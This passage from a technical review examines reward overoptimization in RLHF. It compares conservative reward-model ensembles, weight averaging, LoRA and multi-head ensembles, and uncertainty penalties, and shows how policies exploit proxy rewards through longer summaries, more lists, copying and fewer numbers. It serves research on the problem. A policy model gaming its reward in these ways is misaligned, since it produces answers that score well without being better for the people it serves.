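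Coste and colleagues had found that a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to stop the decline under WCO and UWO. The coefficients in the two papers are not equivalent, because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the rewards it is subtracted from.

PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking in the XL runs than T5-XXL did, although the XL rows look safe. By PaLM 2's judgments, win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can evidently miss errors it shares with them.

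### Faults that the ensembles did not remove

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the optimized answers with the training data and found five changes that pretrain ensembles of T5-large models did not prevent.

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the human data it was about 8 percent among both preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no liking for lists.
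- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, although the summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected.
- Summaries on TL;DR also copied more. The longest stretch of text shared with the original post doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers. A summary that states fewer specifics has fewer chances to contradict its source.

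For comparison, the researchers trained policies on each ensemble member separately, and these generally showed the same changes. The evidence is weakest for lists, where only three of the five members' policies reached about 50 percent. The ensemble in this analysis averaged its members' scores, so a conservative rule might have limited the lists somewhat. It would have been less likely to limit the changes in length, which every member's policy showed.

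The researchers attribute these failures to how ensembles behave far from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but to underestimate it far from the data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose that the preferred summaries in the training data are slightly longer, and that five reward models have learned to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per hundred extra characters. The models almost agree, and each has learned a real pattern in the data. A summary with 300 extra characters then gains 3.0 points under the mean, 2.7 under WCO and 2.98 under UWO with λ = 0.5. The variance grows with length, but the UWO score would keep rising until a summary had 20,000 extra characters.

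### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

The earlier example had a good answer A, and an answer B that a single member overrated. Add a bad answer C, to which the five members wrongly give 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Its mean is 2.0, its lowest score is 1.9 and its UWO score is 2.00. The highest values for A or B on these measures are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.00 respectively, so every rule picks C. The variance of C's scores is 0.004, the same as for A, so disagreement between the members does not reveal the error.

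A formula shows how much averaging can help between these extremes. Suppose that each of k members makes an error with variance σ², and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With five members and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance is 0.2σ². At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.84σ², and it cannot fall below 0.8σ² however many members are added.

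Disagreement, by contrast, falls as the correlation ρ rises. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that the expected variance among the members' scores is (1 − ρ)σ²(k − 1)/k if they share a zero point. For five members, this is 0.8σ² at ρ = 0 and only 0.16σ² at ρ = 0.8. UWO's penalty is therefore smallest when the average is least reliable. The same paper proves that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every member rates an answer one point too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and every member were right. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a human check.

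In practice, models' errors can be correlated enough to matter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

Changing the random seed adds modest variety, since Eisenstein's pretrained models still shared an architecture and a text corpus. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, differed systematically in their values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and quantity of the preference data. Ensemble members built on one family would share its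 biases, which is an argument for mixing families.

But mixing model families does not guarantee success either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that averaged the verdicts of four prompted models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy's training still collapsed late, as it did with one evaluator. One of the four models was the policy itself and none was a trained reward model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ensembles like Coste's.

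The formula may also explain why ensembles looked better on Coste's data than on human comparisons, though neither group tested this. Coste's five ensemble members were trained on the same randomly flipped labels, so their errors were not fully independent, but random flips favour no particular kind of answer. What a model learns from them is mostly accidental, and its effect on new answers probably depends on the seed, which keeps ρ low. If human annotators systematically overvalue length, every member can learn that preference, and ρ is high. Coste's labels could not contain a bias of this kind, because the gold model that supplied them also defined the true score.

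The sample answers fit this explanation, since Coste's conservative ensembles shortened repetitive answers while Eisenstein's ensembles doubled the length of summaries. However, the two studies also used different models, tasks and combination rules. A direct test would be to train the same ensembles on two data sets with the same number of wrong labels, where the errors are random in one set and biased towards a feature such as length in the other.

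### Two objections to Coste's method

*Helping or Herding?* raises another problem with taking the minimum. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. One member could score every answer about cooking 3 points higher and every answer about tax 3 points lower, and shifting its overall average to zero would not remove these offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every prompt's scores towards a common zero.

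The objection applies to Coste's WCO and UWO, but not to the mean. Coste's results suggest that the offsets were not large. If they had been, the same member would always have given the lowest score for a given prompt, and WCO would have amounted to using one reward model, with a win rate near 50 percent. Its win rate in Coste's tests was between 57 and 71 percent. Smaller offsets could still have weakened WCO and UWO, and Coste's paper would then understate how well they can work.

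The other objection is that Coste and colleagues plotted gold score against KL divergence using values recorded during each PPO run. A policy partway through a run may be under-trained, so longer training could produce one with a higher reward at the same KL divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training a separate policy at each penalty strength, roughly to convergence.

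The objection doesn't affect Coste's best-of-n results, because best-of-n involves no policy training. For PPO, it weakens any claim about the exact shape of the curves but matters less for the comparison of final scores. In Coste's run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles' scores did not collapse with longer training. That run covered only one penalty strength and one size of reward model, so it can't show whether the other policies had finished improving after 3,000 steps.

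## Weight averaging, cheaper ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory of one and scores every answer five times. This hardly matters with Coste's 44-million-parameter proxies, because at two bytes per parameter all five fit in less than half a gigabyte, but five reward models of 7 billion parameters would need 70 gigabytes. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) timed reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. One model scored a batch of 32 texts in 382 milliseconds, and an ensemble of four took 1,544. The memory an ensemble uses could instead hold one larger reward model, which Gao's results suggest would also reduce overoptimization. From January 2024, several groups tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with memory and computing time closer to those of one model.

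### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed merging the reward models into one. They worked at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for weight averaged reward models. The method has three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained and fine-tuned language model.
2. Train each one separately on the same comparisons, with small differences between the runs.
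3. Average the models parameter by parameter, and score answers with the single model that results.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and the average of two networks trained from scratch usually performs badly. Models fine-tuned from a common pretrained model tend to stay close enough together for averaging to work, a property called linear mode connectivity. For two reward models with parameters φ₁ and φ₂, and any w between 0 and 1, it means that

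Accuracy((1 − w)φ₁ + wφ₂) ≥ (1 − w) × Accuracy(φ₁) + w × Accuracy(φ₂).

If two models judge 75 and 77 percent of comparisons correctly, a model with the average of their weights should judge at least 76 percent correctly. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on 92,000 comparisons between summaries generated by different models from those that generated the training summaries. The gains were small, with all accuracies within about one percentage point of each other.

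Merging identical models would achieve nothing, so the training runs have to differ. The runs used different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates (the share of units switched off at random during training), and started from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run. But all the models need the same pretraining, which rules out the pretrain ensembles that did best in Eisenstein's tests.

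### Why averaging weights may resist wrong labels

To compare weight averaging with prediction averaging, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 percent of the training labels, the same share as in Coste's noisy data. The weight average agreed with the swapped labels less often than the prediction average did, so it had memorized fewer of the errors. It was also slightly more accurate on new summaries.

They explain this with a simplified network, in which a lower layer detects features of an answer and an upper layer gives each feature a weight. Suppose one of five models has learned a useless feature that happens to fit some wrong labels, and the feature adds 1 point to that model's score. Averaging the five scores leaves 0.2 points. Averaging the parameters shrinks both the detection of the feature and its weight to a fifth, which leaves 0.04 points. In general, a feature that each run learns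 with probability p keeps a share p of its effect under prediction averaging and p² under weight averaging. The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that a model learns each one fully or not at all, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect in a real network.

A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full effect under both methods, which is desirable for accuracy but not for length. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, the merged model will probably do so too. Their argument therefore covers random label errors like those in Coste's data, but not a preference that human annotators share. WARM also doesn't subtract uncertainty as Coste does, because a merged model gives a single score and no measure of disagreement.

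### The summarization results

The experiments used the TL;DR summarization task. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labelled the comparisons, and smaller PaLM models served as reward models and policies. In best-of-n with up to 1,000 samples, PaLM-L preferred the summary selected using WARM over a random one up to 92.5 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained for 3,500 steps on a merger of six reward models won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

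PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so any bias in its preferences counted as quality. A separate, larger reward model also scored the WARM policies higher, so the gain is less likely to come entirely from such a bias. But its scores for the WARM policies also declined eventually. Merging ten models delayed the decline longer than merging six but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, as Coste and colleagues had found for their conservative ensembles.

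The evidence that WARM beats prediction ensembles is limited. Ramé and colleagues gave the prediction ensemble only two members to save computation, and averaged their scores. WARM with two members did clearly better in reinforcement learning, although the two methods were almost equally accurate on comparisons. They did not test WARM against a five-member ensemble or against WCO or UWO.

### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

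Ensemble members can also save memory by sharing most of one model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. An ensemble can then store W once and a separate correction for each member. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five members this way in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. With Llama 2 7B as the base, the trained parameters came to 1.25 percent of the model.

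Members that share so much tend to agree too readily. Zhai and colleagues therefore stack the members' A matrices and add a term to the training objective that rewards a high ratio of nuclear norm to Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm measures the overall size of its entries. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular. The reward for an answer is then

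R = mean − β(u − ū),

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, ū is its average over earlier answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps Coste's mean-minus-uncertainty idea, but unlike UWO's ranking of answers, this one doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to them.

On human comparisons of assistant replies, the diverse ensemble was 72.0 percent accurate, a plain LoRA ensemble 71.0 percent and a fully fine-tuned single model 68.5 percent. On TL;DR, with a much smaller base model, the diversity term did not improve accuracy. The reinforcement learning result matters more for Coste's claims because it supports the finding that conservative rules add something to averaging. A policy trained on the mean of the diverse ensemble still overoptimized, but the uncertainty penalty eliminated the decline across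 four random seeds. The main comparison was with a single reward model, so it doesn't measure how much worse a LoRA ensemble is than a fully fine-tuned one. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty can be too harsh on good answers that differ somewhat from the training data.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, share even more. They put three scoring layers, or heads, on one language model and train them together with it. If F(q, a) stands for the features that the shared model computes from a prompt and an answer, and Hᵢ for a head, the reward is

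R(q, a) = the lowest of the Hᵢ(F(q, a)).

This method applies Coste's worst-case optimization (WCO) to heads instead of full models, without subtracting a separate uncertainty term. On AlpacaFarm instructions, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, three heads and three full reward models reached similar gold scores, averaged over three seeds. The heads needed one pass through the comparisons, while the full models had three.

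Neither design can detect an error that all members share. LoRA members can have very different corrections and still all overrate long answers. The heads are even less independent, because if the shared features make a bad answer look like a good one, every head receives the same misleading input.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Its last layer turns an answer into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, φ·e. Training on comparisons determines the weights φ poorly in directions that few training answers cover. The uncertainty of a score is

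U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the embeddings of all training answers, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant, and b sets the overall width. If each embedding has two numbers, c = 1, and all 99 training answers lie at (1, 0), then a new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. Calculating the uncertainty takes little time once M⁻¹ is known.

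The formula doesn't rely on disagreement, so it can flag an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate, as long as the answer's embedding is unlike those in the training data. However, it can't detect a bias in the training data. If annotators overvalue length, the formula gives moderately long answers low uncertainty because similar answers appear in the training data. The theorem behind the formula also assumes an infinitely wide network.

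The training method, AdvPO, uses the estimate less pessimistically than UWO does. Among the sets of weights φ that are consistent with the data, it looks for the one that is worst for the policy's answers as a whole. Suppose one set of weights scores two answers 0 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 0. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives an average of 0, but either set of weights gives an average of 1. AdvPO also measures the policy's score relative to reference answers, such as good answers that people have written. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that keeps UWO's deduction for each answer, which AdvPO replaces, but uses U instead of the ensemble's variance.

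The reward models were trained on human preferences. The ensemble had three 3-billion-parameter members, and the last-layer methods used one 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 and people compared the resulting policies, and some comparisons were ties.

| Comparison (percent of wins / losses) | Assistant replies | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer deduction against ensemble deduction | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
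| AdvPO against ensemble deduction | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO against PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

Much of AdvPO's success on TL;DR comes from the reference answers, since its lead shrinks when PPO also uses them. The first row better isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate, although a 7-billion-parameter reward model may simply be more accurate than three smaller ones.

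Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also penalize unfamiliar answers. Their reward model learns both to score its training answers and to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in them. During reinforcement learning, their method, BSPO, gives a very low value to tokens to which this model assigns almost no probability. To test whether such tokens signal errors, they compared the policy's answers with the initial policy's and measured how often the proxy agreed with a gold model about which was better. It agreed 75.9 percent of the time when the answers contained only familiar tokens, but 58.1 percent when they contained unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar tokens are therefore a useful warning that the proxy may be wrong, and the policy produced more answers containing them as training went on.

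### Coste's rules as baselines

Dai and colleagues ran WCO and UWO with ensembles of four proxy reward models, at sizes from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Most of the baselines, including the ensembles, still overoptimized, while BSPO reached the highest gold score. Dai and colleagues attribute the ensembles' failure to members overrating the same unfamiliar answers.

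Fu and Xue ran the closest test to a replication. Their training procedure broadly follows Coste's, with AlpacaFarm data, 3,000 PPO steps and a KL penalty of 0.01. They used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained four reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and combined them by the mean, WCO and UWO. Their own method copies parts of one model into eight "experts", trains these together, and merges them into a single reward model by a weighted average. Training took about two hours, compared with four for the ensemble, and the merged model scored answers as fast as an ordinary reward model. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the policies.

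| Opponent | UMM-RM, 4 active experts (percent of wins / losses) | UMM-RM, 6 active experts (percent of wins / losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8 / 17.1 | 22.0 / 17.6 |
| UWO | 16.5 / 9.6 | 23.9 / 13.7 |
| WCO | 27.0 / 9.6 | 28.3 / 11.5 |

Both versions did best against WCO and worst against the mean, which suggests that the mean was the strongest of Coste's three rules and WCO the weakest. Coste and colleagues had found the reverse in PPO. The KL penalty of 0.01 doesn't explain the difference, because that setting suited WCO and UWO in Coste's noisy runs, while the mean did best with 0.1. Human labels might explain it, since shared biases leave conservative rules less to correct. But the evidence is indirect, because the table doesn't compare the three rules with each other. The reward models were also weak, and the single TinyLlama model was right on only 44.6 percent of one set of human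 comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report the least favourable results for ensembles. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty and measured each method's highest gold score as an improvement over the initial policy. UWO reached 1.00 and the ensemble mean 0.94, while plain PPO with a single reward model reached 1.20. Their own method reached 1.43. It minimizes regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy under the same error in the reward. They chose regret because guarding against the lowest possible reward can make a policy too cautious. A version that did guard against the lowest reward reached 0.79.

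The comparison puts the ensembles at a disadvantage because their five members were small models such as DistilBERT and MiniLM, while PPO used a reward model of 184 million parameters. The peak score also does not measure how well a conservative rule serves its main purpose, preventing the decline after the peak. With a larger single proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of comparisons, the methods' results were closer together.

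BSPO reached 0.96 in the same test, below UWO and plain PPO, although it had beaten both in Dai and colleagues' experiments. In each of these papers, the new method came first, and the order of the others changed with the models and settings. A baseline's results in a rival's paper are therefore weak evidence of how well it can work.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat Coste's rules as heuristics and derive all three from one expression:

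R = −β log((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β)).

Here β sets how far to trust the ensemble. As β grows, R approaches the mean of the scores, and as β shrinks towards zero, R approaches the lowest score, as in WCO. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the expression equals UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

The earlier answer B, with scores of 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, is far from that case. At β = 1 the full expression gives 0.71, which is between the lowest score and the mean of 1.2. UWO with the matching λ of 0.5 gives 0.22, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues consider a value below every member's score unjustified, but they still recommend the UWO form for small ensembles because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 percent.

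Hahami and colleagues propose setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. With Coste's coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, which is 500 times the value in the PPO example in Coste's code. They ran no experiments and allow for a different multiple of the coefficient, so the formula is more useful for understanding the rules than for choosing λ.

### How later papers cite the result

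Ramé and colleagues cite Coste's work as evidence that averaging predictions reduces reward hacking, but argue that it requires too many computing resources. Zhang and colleagues also object to its memory use. Dai and colleagues cite Coste's paper together with *Helping or Herding?*, which they use to qualify its findings.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends WCO to DPO. Its method trains several policies on different parts of the data and derives a reward from each. It then subtracts from each reward its average over held-out answers to the same prompt, and takes the lowest result. The subtraction addresses Eisenstein's objection that zero points can differ between prompts.

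Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable improvement from three ensemble members to four. Ahmed and colleagues inaccurately cited the paper as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth member, and chose three heads partly for that reason.
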